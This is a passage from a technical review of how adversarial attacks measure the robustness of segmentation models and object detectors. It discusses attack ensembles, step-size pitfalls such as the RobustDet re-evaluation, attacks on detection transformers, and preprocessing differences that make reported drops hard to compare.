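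Selecting attacks by their mIoU on each image does not guarantee that an ensemble will be at least as strong as each of its members. Halmosi and colleagues selected attacks this way. On PASCAL VOC, their ensemble of ten attacks reduced a DeepLabv3 model's class-wise mIoU to 6.20, but one of the ten reduced it to 6.15 alone. For a PSPNet, the figures were 5.37 and 5.34. The differences are tiny, but an evaluator who has saved the counts can avoid the problem by running the greedy search.

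### What stronger attacks did to earlier defences

DDC-AT, a form of adversarial training from 2021, divides pixels into groups and handles them in separate branches of the network during training. A PSPNet trained this way had an mIoU of 10.51 under the 100-step PGD attack by Gu and colleagues. In tests by Croce and colleagues, its mIoU at 8/255 was 1.3 under 300 steps of SegPGD and 0.0 under SEA. Even at 2/255, SEA reduced it to 0.1.

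Before those tests, Halmosi and Jelasity (2023), in *On Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models*, had reached the same conclusion with a different attack. It raised the usual loss on the final prediction while pushing the backbone's output features in a random direction. This hybrid was far more successful on some networks than PGD or an attack on the features alone, and they concluded that DDC-AT only obscured the gradients.

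In later tests by Halmosi and colleagues, no model trained on half clean and half attacked images kept an mIoU above 0.12. These models included all the published DDC-AT models and models trained with SegPGD-AT. Halmosi and colleagues also measured the smallest perturbation needed to make a model misclassify most pixels. DDC-AT and SegPGD-AT models resisted perturbations of up to about 0.5/255, compared with 0.25/255 for ordinary models. This gain is smaller than one step in a colour value, so it has no practical importance.

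The evidence against SegPGD-AT is less direct than the evidence against DDC-AT. Gu and colleagues didn't publish their trained models, so Halmosi and colleagues trained new ones with the original code. The new PSPNet has a clean mIoU of 51.59 on PASCAL VOC, whereas Gu and colleagues reported about 75. Different image processing explains part of this gap, since the published DDC-AT model also scored about eight points lower in the new tests. The other 15 points or so suggest that the retrained model differs from the original. The result shows that the training method can produce a model with no robustness, but the original models remain untested against these attacks.

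### Ten attacks, with different winners

Halmosi and colleagues used ten attacks. Four come from an earlier version of SEA, which had four losses instead of three. Two are their own, PAdam-CE and PAdam-Cos, which use the Adam optimiser to adapt the step size for each colour value. PAdam-CE raises the cross-entropy, and PAdam-Cos lowers the cosine similarity between the model's raw scores for the whole image and the true labels. The other four are ALMAProx, PDPGD and two versions of DAG with different step sizes. These four don't work within a fixed budget, so Halmosi and colleagues limited the resulting perturbations to 8/255 afterwards.

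No attack was best against all models. These are some of the image-wise mIoUs for DeepLabv3 on Cityscapes, where "attacked only" means that training used no clean images:

| Attack | Ordinary | DDC-AT | PGD, attacked only | SegPGD, attacked only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.18 | 49.63 | 33.37 | 32.68 |
| PAdam-CE | 1.39 | 1.09 | 20.66 | **23.11** |
| PAdam-Cos | **0.00** | **0.64** | 22.58 | 25.40 |
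| SEA's JS attack | 0.67 | 0.74 | **17.15** | 25.14 |
| ALMAProx | 1.87 | 1.35 | 30.86 | 30.53 |
| DAG, small steps | 5.48 | 45.29 | 33.51 | 32.80 |
| Worst of all ten | 0.00 | 0.02 | 15.86 | 21.82 |

DAG with small steps cuts the ordinary model's score to 5.48 but leaves DDC-AT at 45.29, only four points below its clean score. PAdam-Cos reduces DDC-AT to 0.64, so testing with small-step DAG alone would greatly overstate its robustness.

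ALMAProx is weak against the two models trained only on attacked images, perhaps because it looks for the smallest perturbation that makes 99% of the pixels wrong, rather than the most harmful one within 8/255. If the perturbation it finds is well above 8/255, cutting it down to that limit can undo most of the damage. A poor result here is therefore weak evidence of how well the attack performs in its intended use.

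For the two models in the right-hand columns, combining all ten attacks lowers the score by 1.3 points more than the best single attack does. This gain is modest, and the larger benefit of a varied set is that the evaluator doesn't have to guess in advance which attack will work best against a new defence.

### Defences that hide their gradients

All three attacks in SEA rely on gradients. Croce and colleagues say that SEA can overestimate the robustness of defences that mask gradients, because it has no black-box attack, which would use only the model's outputs. AutoAttack, the standard attack ensemble for image classifiers, includes a black-box attack for this reason. Croce and colleagues left designing an efficient one for segmentation models to future work.

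They regard the gap as unimportant for adversarially trained models, which don't usually mask gradients, and they checked this with transfer attacks on their robust Segmenter. At 8/255, perturbations computed on an ordinary Segmenter lowered its mIoU only from 28.7 to 28.0, and those computed on a less robust, adversarially trained Segmenter lowered it to 23.8. SEA, which uses the model's own gradients, lowered it to 5.4. If the gradients had been masked, the transferred perturbations might have done as well as SEA or better.

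For a defence that blurs, filters or randomises its input, the same check would be only a minimum, because transferred perturbations are often weak even when nothing is masked. In *SegTrans* (2025), PGD perturbations computed on one segmentation model and applied to another had success rates of 15% to 44%, depending on the models and the dataset. *FSPGD* (2025) proposes a stronger transfer attack, which lowered the target's mIoU more on average than the recent RP-PGD attack did with the same budget and number of steps. Adding such an attack to SEA would partly fill the gap, but a transferred perturbation isn't fitted to the defended model.

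### Attacks and benchmarks since 2024

SEA and the ten-attack ensemble date from 2024, and newer work hasn't always used them as its standard. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025), a large benchmark, used a robust UPerNet from Croce and colleagues as one of its two examples of robust segmentation models. At 8/255, it lists an mIoU of 43.73 after ten steps of CosPGD with the APGD optimiser, compared with 34.6 under SEA. It also lists an mIoU of 79.47 under a similar version of SegPGD, but this is higher than the model's clean score of 75.20, so the mIoU and the accuracy of 48.60 printed beside it were probably swapped. The paper concludes that segmentation models still need to improve significantly before they are reliable under attack.

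*Erosion Attack for Adversarial Training to Enhance Semantic Segmentation Robustness* (2026) introduces EroSeg, an attack that can also generate images for adversarial training. The paper compares it with PGD, SegPGD, CosPGD and RP-PGD on PASCAL VOC, using 3 to 50 steps each, but not with SEA. EroSeg brings mIoU below 3% within ten steps. Ordinary models already fall to zero under the 2024 ensembles, and Gu and colleagues' ordinary PSPNet fell to 5.21 after ten steps of plain PGD, so on such models the gain is mainly in speed, which is useful for adversarial training. Showing that EroSeg also gives a tighter bound on robustness would require it to lower a robust model's score further than SEA does.

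Promptable models segment the object that the user indicates with a point, a box or a text description. *Universal Cross-Prompt Adversarial Attacks on Promptable Concept Segmentation* (2026) attacks models from the SAM (Segment Anything Model) series with perturbations designed to work across prompts. On images from the SA-CO dataset, mIoU fell from 78.42 to 3.96, and segmentation with text prompts was affected most. Perturbations made for one SAM model also lowered the scores of others. Robustness tests on promptable models therefore need to vary the prompt as well as the attack, since a perturbation computed for a single prompt may understate the damage an attacker could do across many.

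## How the choice of attack changes the measured robustness of object detectors

Attacks on segmentation models differ mainly in how they weight the pixels. Someone attacking a detector also has to choose which output to damage, because a detector predicts where each object is, what it is and, in many designs, whether there is an object at all. Each of these predictions has its own term in the training loss, and a defence that works against an attack that increases one term can fail against an attack that increases another.

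### The parts of the loss

Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey and Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks in Object Detection*, describe the usual loss for a candidate box as a weighted sum of three parts. Without the weights, it is

$$L = L_{\text{cls}} + L_{\text{loc}} + L_{\text{obj}}.$$

The classification loss L_cls is the cross-entropy of the class prediction. The localization or regression loss L_loc grows as the predicted position and size move away from the true ones. The objectness loss is

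$$L_{\text{obj}}=-p\log\hat p-(1-p)\log(1-\hat p),$$

where p is 1 if the box contains an object and 0 if it doesn't, and p̂ is the detector's estimate. Some detectors, such as SSD, have no objectness score and use an extra class called "background" instead.

| Output attacked | Effect on the detections |
|---|---|
| Class scores | objects get the wrong label, or pass for background and disappear |
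| Box position and size | boxes shift, shrink or grow |
| Objectness, pushed down | objects disappear |
| Objectness, pushed up | boxes appear where there is no object |

Raising the objectness loss makes a detector both miss real objects and detect false ones, because it lowers the predicted objectness p̂ on real objects and raises it on background. TOG, a family of attacks from 2020, has a separate version for each aim. *LipSSD* (2026) lists these versions as vanishing, fabrication and mislabelling.

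Many early attacks and defences ignored objectness. Choi and Tian (2022), in *Adversarial Attack and Defense of YOLO Detectors in Autonomous Driving Scenarios*, attacked each part of the YOLOv4 detector's loss separately. They report that attacks on objectness were 45.17% more effective than attacks on the other parts on the KITTI street scenes, and 43.50% more effective on a set of traffic images from COCO. This is probably because YOLO detectors multiply objectness into the final confidence, so lowering objectness removes a box whatever its class. Testing a YOLO defence without attacking objectness can therefore miss its main weakness.

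### From the loss to the mAP

The loss covers thousands of candidate boxes, while mAP covers only the boxes the detector reports. For the loss, the training code assigns each candidate either to a labelled object, usually by overlap, or to the background. The localization loss counts only candidates assigned to an object. When the detector runs, non-maximum suppression (NMS) keeps the most confident box of each class, deletes boxes of the same class that overlap it too much, and repeats this with the rest. The evaluation code then does its own matching of the boxes that are left to the true objects, in order of confidence.

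An attack can therefore raise the loss a lot without lowering mAP. Suppose three candidate boxes fit a pedestrian well, with confidences of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. Normally, NMS keeps the first and deletes the other two. If an attack pushes the first down to 0.01, the loss rises sharply, but NMS then keeps the second box and the pedestrian still counts as found, so the attack has to suppress all three. As in segmentation, the attack can also keep raising the loss on candidates that the detector already gets wrong, which does little to lower mAP.

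Attacks can also target NMS itself. Nguyen and colleagues describe an attack called Daedalus, which raises the confidence of the candidate boxes and reduces the overlap between them. NMS then deletes fewer boxes, and the detector reports many nonexistent objects.

NMS either keeps a box or deletes it, which gives an attacker no useful gradient, so attacks normally target the candidate boxes before this step. The adaptive attacks in *AdROD* (2026), a paper on a patch defence for driving, do the same. Transformer detectors such as DETR don't use NMS. Their training matches each object to exactly one prediction, so they should have fewer spare boxes for an object when an attack suppresses the best one.

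### How a smaller step size broke RobustDet

*Adversarially-Aware Robust Object Detector* (Dong, Wei and Lin, 2022) proposed a defence, RobustDet, that seemed to avoid the usual trade-off between clean and robust performance. A small network, the discriminator, estimates whether an image has been attacked. RobustDet mixes several sets of convolution filters in proportions that depend on this estimate, so it can process clean and attacked images differently.

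Dong and colleagues reported that RobustDet had a clean AP50 of 75.4 on PASCAL VOC, only 2.1 points below an ordinary SSD. At a perturbation budget of 8/255, its AP50 was 41.5 under an attack on the classification loss and 45.2 under an attack on the localization loss. Earlier adversarially trained versions of SSD scored about 50 on clean images and below 30 under the classification attack.

Li, Chen and Hu (2023), in *On the Importance of Backbone to the Adversarial Robustness of Object Detectors*, re-tested RobustDet with its published code and trained model. They used PGD with 20 steps and the same budget, and report changing only the step size. Earlier papers had used a step as large as the whole budget, ε. Li and colleagues tried ε, ε/2, ε/4 and ε/10, and found that ε/4 worked best.

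The step size determines which perturbations PGD can reach. If the attack starts from the clean image and moves each colour value by 8 at every step, within a limit of 8, the total change to each value can only be −8, 0 or +8. With steps of 2, the change can take nine values, and later steps can partly reverse earlier ones.

Li and colleagues ran three attacks: one on the classification loss, one on the regression loss, and one on both that also corrects for unequal numbers of objects per class. They tested these versions of SSD on the 4,952 test images of PASCAL VOC 2007, with AP50 as the score:

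| Training method | Clean | Classification attack | Regression attack | Attack on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.2 | 1.3 | 5.3 | 1.4 |
| Plain adversarial training | 54.8 | 20.7 | 37.7 | 20.3 |
| MTD | 55.3 | 19.6 | 38.1 | 19.6 |
| CWAT | 54.2 | 21.0 | 38.5 | 20.4 |
| RobustDet (AARD) | 75.4 | 0.7 | 3.9 | 1.0 |

RobustDet's score under the classification attack fell from the claimed 41.5 to 0.7, below the ordinary SSD's score. According to Li and colleagues, the discriminator reacted only to large perturbations, and several small updates easily bypassed it. The scores fit this explanation, since RobustDet performs almost exactly like an ordinary detector with and without an attack, as it would if the discriminator classified attacked images as clean.

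This result needs less corroboration than most, because a perturbation that stays within the budget and defeats the model proves that the model isn't robust to it. The tested model's clean score also matches the one Dong and colleagues published. They claimed a score of 45.9 for a second version, which was also trained to reconstruct the clean image. The re-evaluation appears to cover only the first version, but the second relies on the same discriminator.

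Dong and colleagues tested RobustDet under PGD with one, five, ten and 20 steps, under DAG with 150 steps, and under CWA, the class-balanced attack that CWAT uses in training. It performed well in every test, and they concluded that it could handle attacks somewhat different from those it was trained on. But varying the number of steps doesn't show how the model performs at other step sizes, and the main text of their paper doesn't state the step size. RobustDet's high score on clean images was also a reason for suspicion, because every other adversarially trained SSD in their comparison lost at least 25 points on clean images.

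MTD is Zhang and Wang's 2019 method, and CWAT is a 2021 method that gives each class a similar weight in the training attack. Both are much more robust than RobustDet, but neither clearly beats plain adversarial training, which uses a single attack on the detector's combined loss. Under the classification attack, MTD, CWAT and plain adversarial training all score between 19.6 and 21.0 on SSD and between 18.2 and 19.1 on Faster R-CNN, a more accurate detector.

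In Zhang and Wang's own tests, MTD did better than plain training and scored 29.1 under a classification attack, almost ten points more than in the re-evaluation. But Li and colleagues seem to have trained their own version of MTD, since its clean score is 55.3 and the original's was 48.0. The ten-point difference therefore doesn't measure the strength of the new attack.

### Why attacks on the boxes alone flatter a defence

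The adversarially trained SSDs have almost twice as high an AP50 under the regression attack as under the classification attack. A paper that reported only the regression attack would show a drop of 17 points for MTD instead of 36.

The gap can be larger still. Li and colleagues also tested three kinds of detector on COCO, at a budget of 4/255. All had ordinary backbones and plain adversarial training. FCOS makes its predictions in one stage, Faster R-CNN in two, and DN-DETR is a transformer:

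| AP50 on COCO | Clean | Classification attack | Regression attack | Attack on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 41.2 | 18.6 | 33.7 | 22.1 |
| FCOS | 35.6 | 17.7 | 33.9 | 16.6 |
| DN-DETR | 44.8 | 18.4 | 43.6 | 17.5 |

DN-DETR loses 1.2 points under the regression attack and 27.3 under the attack on both losses. Starting from an adversarially pre-trained backbone raises the scores of all three detectors, but the gap between the attacks remains.

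The metric is one reason for the high scores. AP50 doesn't penalize a shift that leaves a box's IoU at 0.5 or more, so it can miss much of the damage from the regression attack. AP75 or COCO mAP would probably show more of this damage.

The loss itself is another reason, because it measures how far a box is from the object and keeps growing after the box has missed. The attack can therefore keep moving boxes that already count as misses, while the classes and confidences may hardly change. PGD can similarly keep raising the loss on pixels that are already misclassified.

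Adversarially trained detectors also seem to protect their boxes better than their labels. Dong and colleagues found that the classification loss rose far more when attacked than the localization loss did. In their example images, the boxes of the adversarially trained detectors stayed closer to the objects than those of the ordinary SSD.

The regression attack does work on undefended detectors. It cuts Faster R-CNN's score to 0.1 on COCO and SSD's to 5.3 on PASCAL VOC, presumably because disrupting the shared backbone also causes classification errors. An attack that succeeds on an undefended detector may therefore still be too weak to evaluate a defence.

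Attacking the classification and regression losses together isn't always strongest. On FCOS and DN-DETR, the combined attack lowers AP50 by about one point more than the classification attack, but on Faster R-CNN it leaves AP50 3.5 points higher than the classification attack does. Adding the regression loss changes the direction of every step, which seems to weaken the attack overall on Faster R-CNN.

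In an error analysis, Li and colleagues found that the classification attack mainly made detectors miss objects or report background as objects. They also conclude that robustness for each object size follows the clean accuracy for that size, but their figures only partly support this. Under the classification attack, Faster R-CNN keeps 49% of its clean AP for large objects but only 31% for small ones. FCOS keeps 52% and 38%, while DN-DETR keeps 38% and 36%. For Faster R-CNN and FCOS, AP is therefore lower for small objects before the attack and also falls by a larger share under it.

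### Detection transformers and failed transfer attacks

Published attacks on detection transformers long gave the impression that these models were hard to attack. At the ICCV conference in 2025, Yahn, Tekin and colleagues, in *Adversarial Attention Perturbations for Large Object Detection Transformers*, presented a white-box attack called AFOG that reduced many of them to very low scores. AFOG is a form of PGD with two quantities to adjust, a perturbation P and a map A that gives each pixel a weight. At each step, it forms the attacked image

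$$x_{\text{adv}}=\Pi\,(x+A\odot P),$$

where ⊙ multiplies the two pixel by pixel and Π returns the result to the budget. The attack then computes the gradient of the combined class and box loss and updates both P and A, so that the changes concentrate where they do most damage. AFOG treats the detector's own output on the clean image as the correct answer.

There are two variants. AFOG-V pushes the detector towards an empty list of objects. AFOG-F pushes it to report all its candidates, including the doubtful ones, with full confidence. Yahn and colleagues ran all three versions on 12 detection transformers, using COCO images, ten steps and a budget of 0.031, or about 8/255. These are half of their mAP results:

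| Detector | Clean | AFOG | AFOG-V | AFOG-F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DETR, ResNet-50 backbone | 42.1 | 4.1 | 4.5 | 9.8 |
| AlignDETR | 51.4 | 18.1 | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| ViTDet | 54.9 | 3.8 | 0.9 | 2.8 |
| Swin-L | 56.8 | 7.3 | 2.4 | 8.6 |
| EVA | 62.1 | 12.2 | 4.1 | 8.7 |
| DETA | 62.9 | 25.6 | 3.7 | 4.3 |

Under the general version of the attack, the 12 detectors score between 3.8 and 25.6, and DETA looks by far the most robust. Using each detector's lowest score of the three narrows the range to between 0.9 and 5.1 and puts DETA slightly below the basic DETR, so nearly all the apparent differences in robustness came from using only one attack.

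AFOG's weight map contributes less to the attack than white-box access does. Removing the map made AFOG 15.1% less effective on average and 30.6% less effective on InternImage, where the difference was largest. InternImage scores 7.3 under the full attack and would score about 10 without the map, so a fairly standard PGD attack on the detector's own gradients would have caused most of the drop.

Yahn and colleagues also compared AFOG with results that they took from other papers. For Swin, most of these came from transfer attacks:

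| Attack | Type | Budget | DETR | Swin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAG | transfer | 0.063 | 28.6 | 50.7 |
| RAP | transfer | 0.063 | 24.7 | 49.5 |
| GHFD | transfer | 0.063 | 12.7 | 42.3 |
| AFOG | white-box | 0.031 | 4.1 | 7.3 |

The transfer attacks had twice the budget but left Swin with an mAP of at least 42. Those results alone could make Swin look resistant to adversarial perturbations. Yahn and colleagues describe AFOG's result on Swin as an 82.7% improvement on the next strongest attack, but the comparison mostly measures the advantage of knowing the model.

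A successful transfer attack proves that the target detector is vulnerable, but a failed one is only weak evidence of robustness. The target may have no damaging perturbation within the budget, or the perturbation may exploit features that only the source model uses. The mAP is high in both cases.

Attacks transfer better between similar detectors. Li and colleagues attacked an adversarially trained DN-DETR using perturbations computed on five other adversarially trained detectors. DN-DETR's clean AP50 was 49.1. Perturbations from the two detectors with the same backbone lowered it to about 34, and perturbations from the three with a different backbone lowered it to between 35.3 and 35.9. The white-box attack lowered it to 27.7, so even the strongest transfer attack underestimated the drop by about six points.

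AFOG isn't the strongest attack on every detector. On YOLOv3, an older convolutional detector, TOG reduced mAP to 0.56, while AFOG reduced it to slightly more than 2. All the detectors in the study were undefended, so the results don't show how well AFOG works against defended detectors.

### Taking the worst case for AP

Combining several attacks into one robust score by keeping the worst attack on each image doesn't guarantee the lowest AP, because AP depends on a ranking of the boxes from all images together.

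Suppose a test set contains ten people, one per image, and the detector finds nine of them, each with a confidence of 0.6, and produces no false boxes. On the tenth image, attack A makes the detector miss the person. Attack B instead leaves the person's box at a confidence of 0.95 and adds five false boxes at 0.9.

| Attack on the tenth image | AP within that image | AP over the test set |
|---|---|---|
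| A: the person disappears | 0 | 0.90 |
| B: five confident false boxes | 1.0 | 0.70 |

Within the image alone, attack B appears harmless because the true box ranks first. Over the whole test set, its false boxes rank above nine correct detections from other images, which lowers precision at almost every recall level. Choosing the worst attack by each image's own AP would therefore select A and miss the larger drop caused by B.

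Choosing by the loss isn't reliable either. During adversarial training, Choi and Tian generate three perturbations per image, one from each part of the loss, and keep the one with the highest total loss. This makes sense in training, where the aim is to reduce the loss. In an evaluation, it could favour a perturbation that raises the loss on an object the detector already misses over one that makes it miss a second object.

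The simplest sound method is to run each attack on the whole test set and report the lowest score. Using different attacks on different images could lower the score further. To choose them, an evaluator could adapt the greedy search that Croce and colleagues use for mIoU, switching the attack on an image only when that lowers AP over the whole test set.

The search would be slower than for segmentation, because each trial has to rank the boxes again instead of adding and subtracting pixel counts. With 5,000 images and three attacks, one round takes 10,000 trials. Testing changes on small groups of images would reduce that number. Li and colleagues report a separate score for each attack instead of combining them.

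Nguyen and colleagues allow either the mean or the worst case as an overall measure, but a defence can raise its mean by resisting weak attacks. *Using Feature Alignment Can Improve Clean Average Precision and Adversarial Robustness* (2020) averages AP50 over PGD with one, three, five and ten steps, then averages the result with the clean score. A detector that scored 80 on clean images and 40, 20, 10 and 2 under the four attacks would average 18 under attack and score 49 overall, although an attacker could reduce its AP50 to 2.

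The attacks in that paper are also weak because the step size is the budget ε divided by the number of steps. If the attack starts from the clean image, a colour value can reach the limit only if every step pushes it in the same direction. With 20 steps of ε/4, as in the re-evaluation of RobustDet, a value can cross the whole permitted range twice.

### The lack of a standard ensemble

Evaluators of image classifiers can use AutoAttack, which combines two versions of APGD with two other attacks, FAB and the black-box Square (*Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy*, 2026). Its settings are fixed, so the evaluator can't accidentally choose a poor step size, the mistake that hid RobustDet's weakness.

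Li and colleagues decided against running AutoAttack on detectors because it is slow and some of its attacks apply only to classification. No equivalent for detectors seems to be in general use, though one may exist. In 2024, Nguyen and colleagues wrote that standardized evaluation protocols were urgently needed. The detection part of *SemSegBench & DetecBench*, published in 2025, supports a wide range of detectors but offers only FGSM, PGD and BIM, an iterative attack similar to PGD. It also leaves the attack settings to the user.

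Until a standard exists, an evaluator has to assemble a set of attacks. Published results justify including separate attacks on the classification loss and the combined loss, an attack on objectness if the detector has such a score, and versions designed to remove objects or create false ones. Each attack should run with several step sizes, all smaller than the budget. A transfer attack from a detector with the same backbone takes little extra work and can reveal masked gradients.

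## Why drops from different papers cannot be compared directly

Croce and colleagues report an mIoU of 75.9 for the published DDC-AT model on unmodified PASCAL VOC images, while Halmosi and colleagues report 67.5 for the same trained network. Strong attacks reduce the mIoU to zero in both tests, so the absolute drop is 76 points in one paper and under 68 in the other. A gap of eight points between two competing defences would count as a substantial result, but here it comes from how the evaluation code handles the images.

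Papers usually state the attack and the budget but describe the rest of the evaluation pipeline, the steps from image file to score, in less detail. Halmosi and colleagues had to get some details of earlier evaluations from the code because the papers did not document them.

### Choosing, resizing and cropping the images

Attacks are slow, so some papers test only part of a dataset, and two papers that use the same dataset may measure the drop on different images. The evaluation of the OSFD attack on detectors, for example, used 2,000 images sampled from PASCAL VOC 2012. Croce and colleagues used all 1,449 validation images for their main results, but only 160 random ones to compare their attacks with ALMAProx. A PASCAL VOC image contains between one and two object classes on average, so a sample of 160 has only about eleven images per class, too few for a stable class-wise mIoU.

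A sample of 160 images was enough for that comparison because the gap was so large. Croce and colleagues measured the share of images on which an attack failed to mislabel 99% of the pixels. On their robust model at 32/255, ALMAProx failed on 77% of the images and their own attack failed on none. A different 160 images would be very unlikely to close that gap, but could easily reverse a two-point difference between two defences.

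The next difference is the size and shape of the image that the network receives. Three procedures are in use for PASCAL VOC:

| | Croce and colleagues | Halmosi and colleagues | DDC-AT and SegPGD papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of the image attacked | central crop of 473 × 473, after scaling to 512 × 512 | whole image, one side scaled to 512 | overlapping tiles |
| Prediction on attacked images | one pass | one pass | average over tiles |
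| Prediction on clean images | one pass | one pass | average over tiles and over a mirrored copy |

The central crop discards about 15% of the image area, including any object entirely outside the crop. Halmosi and colleagues keep the whole image, but they resize the longer side to 512 pixels according to their main text and the shorter side according to their supplement. A photograph of 500 by 375 pixels would become 512 by 384 under the first description and 683 by 512 under the second. The larger version has 78% more pixels, and every object in it is a third wider and taller. A network can perform differently on objects at the two sizes, and the larger image gives the attacker more colour values to change.

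Tiling cuts the image into overlapping square tiles, runs the network on each and averages the predictions where the tiles overlap, which usually improves them. Tiling also complicates the threat model, because the attack runs on each tile separately. A pixel in an overlap can receive one change in the left tile and a different one in the right tile. Unless the code merges these changes, no single attacked image corresponds to the reported score.

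The mirrored copy affects the drop more directly. The DDC-AT and SegPGD evaluations flip each clean image, run the network again, flip the prediction back and average it with the original prediction. They skip this step for attacked images. According to Halmosi and colleagues, the mirroring raises the clean scores rather significantly. Every point it adds to the clean score adds a point to the drop, although the attack does no extra damage.

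Halmosi and colleagues reproduced the published values when they applied the original processing. This is good evidence that DDC-AT lost eight points in their tests because of their different processing and not because of a faulty copy of the model.

### What epsilon limits

Two attacks with the same ε can change an image by very different amounts, and one reason is the scale of the colour values. Most code converts them from the range 0 to 255 to the range 0 to 1, where a budget of 8/255 is 0.0314. Many networks then standardise the values by subtracting a mean and dividing by a standard deviation of about 0.225. If a programmer applies a budget of 0.03 after this division instead of before it, the attack can move each value by only 1.7 of the 255 steps.

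Even rounding the attack budget can change the measured drop. Halmosi and colleagues give their budget as 8/255 in the main text and as 0.03, or 7.65/255, in the supplement. On the robust UPerNet of Croce and colleagues, mIoU falls by 30.3 points between 4/255 and 8/255, or about 7.6 points per 1/255. If the curve is roughly straight there, the difference of 0.35/255 would change mIoU by between two and three points.

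Saving an attacked image to a file can undo the attack completely. Ordinary image files store colour values as whole numbers from 0 to 255, while attack code works with fractions. Croce and colleagues cut an ordinary UPerNet's mIoU from 77.2 to 36.9 with a budget of 0.25/255. Rounding to whole numbers would remove this perturbation and return the score to 77.2, because no colour value has changed by more than 0.25. At 8/255, rounding changes the perturbation much less, but saving the images as JPEG files also compresses them, which can weaken the attack further.

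The size of the allowed change is even more ambiguous in attacks on detectors. Winter and colleagues compared the settings of recent attacks with the changes they produced. In EBAD, ε is a strict limit on the final change to any colour value. In CAA, it limits only the change made at each step, so three steps of 10 in the same direction can move a value by 30. OSFD with ε set to 5 produced a final change of 7. PhantomSponges, which makes a detector report nonexistent objects, uses a setting of 70, but this refers to the ℓ2 norm, the square root of the sum of all squared changes in the image.

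Winter and colleagues also measured how different the attacked images look, using LPIPS. This measure compares the two images' internal features in a neural network trained on image classification, and it follows human judgements better than pixel differences do. A higher value means a more visible change:

| Attack and setting | What the setting limits | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|
| EBAD, 10 | the final change to any colour value | 0.11 |
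| OSFD, 5 | not the final change, which reaches 7 | 0.19 |
| CAA, 30 | the change at each step | 0.31 |
| EBAD, 50 | the final change to any colour value | 0.62 |

OSFD has the smallest ℓ∞ change in the benchmark but alters the appearance of the image more than EBAD does at 10. Winter and colleagues found the changes hard to see below an LPIPS of about 0.2 and visible above 0.3, though this was their own impression and they did not test it with viewers. LPIPS also varies a lot between images, with a standard deviation of 0.13 for CAA at 30.

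The ℓ∞ budget remains usable for judging a defence as long as all papers apply it to the final image. LPIPS instead indicates whether someone would notice the attack. A table that lists only "ε = 10" for both EBAD and CAA doesn't give enough information to judge a defence or to tell whether someone would notice the attacks.

### The same attack in different code

TOG, the family of attacks on detectors from 2020, nearly destroys the version of YOLOv3 that comes with its own code. Winter and colleagues ran the same perturbations on the YOLOv3 in MMDetection, a widely used library of detectors:

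| mAP of YOLOv3 | Clean | General attack | Objects vanish | False objects | Mislabelling (least likely class) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version supplied with TOG | 78.7 | 1.9 | 17.2 | 37.1 | 16.4 |
| Version in MMDetection | 75.8 | 59.5 | 66.9 | 68.2 | 69.7 |

Both rows would appear in a paper as "YOLOv3 under TOG". The networks share a design but not an implementation, so a white-box attack on one is a transfer attack on the other. With no defence in either case, the general attack causes a drop of 77 points as a white-box attack and 16 as a transfer attack.

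Resizing after the attack can have a similar effect. AFOG, the attack on detection transformers, first resizes the image and then computes the perturbation. Winter and colleagues ran it on DETR with a maximum change of 30. DETR's mAP was 13.2 on the attacked images without further resizing, but 66.6 when the researchers first scaled them back to their original dimensions. Resizing blends neighbouring pixels, which destroys a finely tuned perturbation.

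Winter and colleagues left AFOG out of their benchmark for this reason, since they were interested in attacks that work under varied conditions. The result doesn't show that DETR is safe once the image has been resized. An attacker who expects the resizing can include it in the gradient computation, as Arnab and colleagues did for input transformations in 2018, so the higher score applies only to an attacker who doesn't know about the resizing.

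An attack's objective can also differ between papers. Halmosi and colleagues followed an earlier paper in leaving background pixels out of the objective of DAG, ALMAProx and PDPGD on PASCAL VOC. These attacks therefore aren't optimized to mislabel the background, which covers most of the pixels, but the reported pixel accuracy includes it. Running DAG against all pixels could give a much lower accuracy for the same model.

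Results can also vary when researchers reimplement an attack whose code is not public. Croce and colleagues wrote their own versions of SegPGD and CosPGD, tuned the step size only at budgets of 4/255 and 8/255, and extrapolated it to the other budgets. A reimplemented attack can therefore look weak because of the new code or a poor setting.

### A borrowed score with an asterisk

Croce and colleagues could not test SegPGD-AT for comparison with their own models because the trained model isn't public. Their table instead repeats the published robust mIoU of 17.0 at 8/255, with a note that it comes from 100 steps of SegPGD, a much weaker test than SEA.

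The paper's own PSPNet, which has the same backbone as the SegPGD-AT model, scores 11.2 under SEA, 5.8 points below SegPGD-AT in the table. These scores don't show which PSPNet is more robust, because the change of attack alone could account for the whole difference. On the UPerNet, replacing SegPGD with SEA at the same budget lowered the score by 6.8 points, even though SegPGD ran for 300 steps there. Without the table's note, a reader could take the 5.8-point gap as evidence that SegPGD-AT is more robust.

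Scores under different attacks can still be compared when the model with the higher score faced the stronger attack. The UPerNet from Croce and colleagues scores 34.6 under SEA, the stronger attack, while SegPGD-AT scores 17.0 under a weaker one. A stronger attack could only lower the 17.0, so the UPerNet is ahead by at least 17.6 points. The tiled evaluation probably also favoured SegPGD-AT. However, this compares complete models, which differ in architecture and backbone as well as training.

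### From predictions to a score

The same predictions can get different scores from different metric code. ADE20K is usually scored on 150 classes, without the background. Croce and colleagues count background as an additional class because an attacker can change those pixels too. An ordinary UPerNet trained on all 151 classes has a clean mIoU of 43.8 and a pixel accuracy of 80.2 if the code ignores the background, but 41.1 and 75.5 if it includes it. A reader who saw these two mIoU values in different papers could conclude that one model was better, although the same model can produce both.

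In detection, the confidence cut-off and the IoU threshold have similar effects. In the evaluation of the vanishing attack ASC, a detection is correct if its IoU exceeds 0.5 and its confidence exceeds a threshold that depends on the detector. The training data can also differ from the test data. Winter and colleagues test COCO-trained detectors on PASCAL VOC 2007 images, with an IoU threshold of 0.5. DETR's clean mAP is 80.3 in this set-up but 42.1 in the tests by Yahn and colleagues on COCO, so an absolute drop of 50 points is possible only in the first set-up.

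Finally, some published tables contain errors. Croce and colleagues give the clean mIoU of their robust UPerNet as 75.9 in one table and 75.2 in two others. The version trained with two attack steps instead of five also scores 75.9, so a copying error is likely. In Halmosi and colleagues' results for DeepLabv3 on Cityscapes, the main text and the supplement assign the same scores to different attacks. The scores listed under PAdam-Cos in the main text are listed under DAG with large steps in the supplement. The supplement's scores for PDPGD, including those for the tiny model on PASCAL VOC, may therefore belong to another attack. The scores for all ten attacks combined don't depend on these labels.

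### One model in two papers

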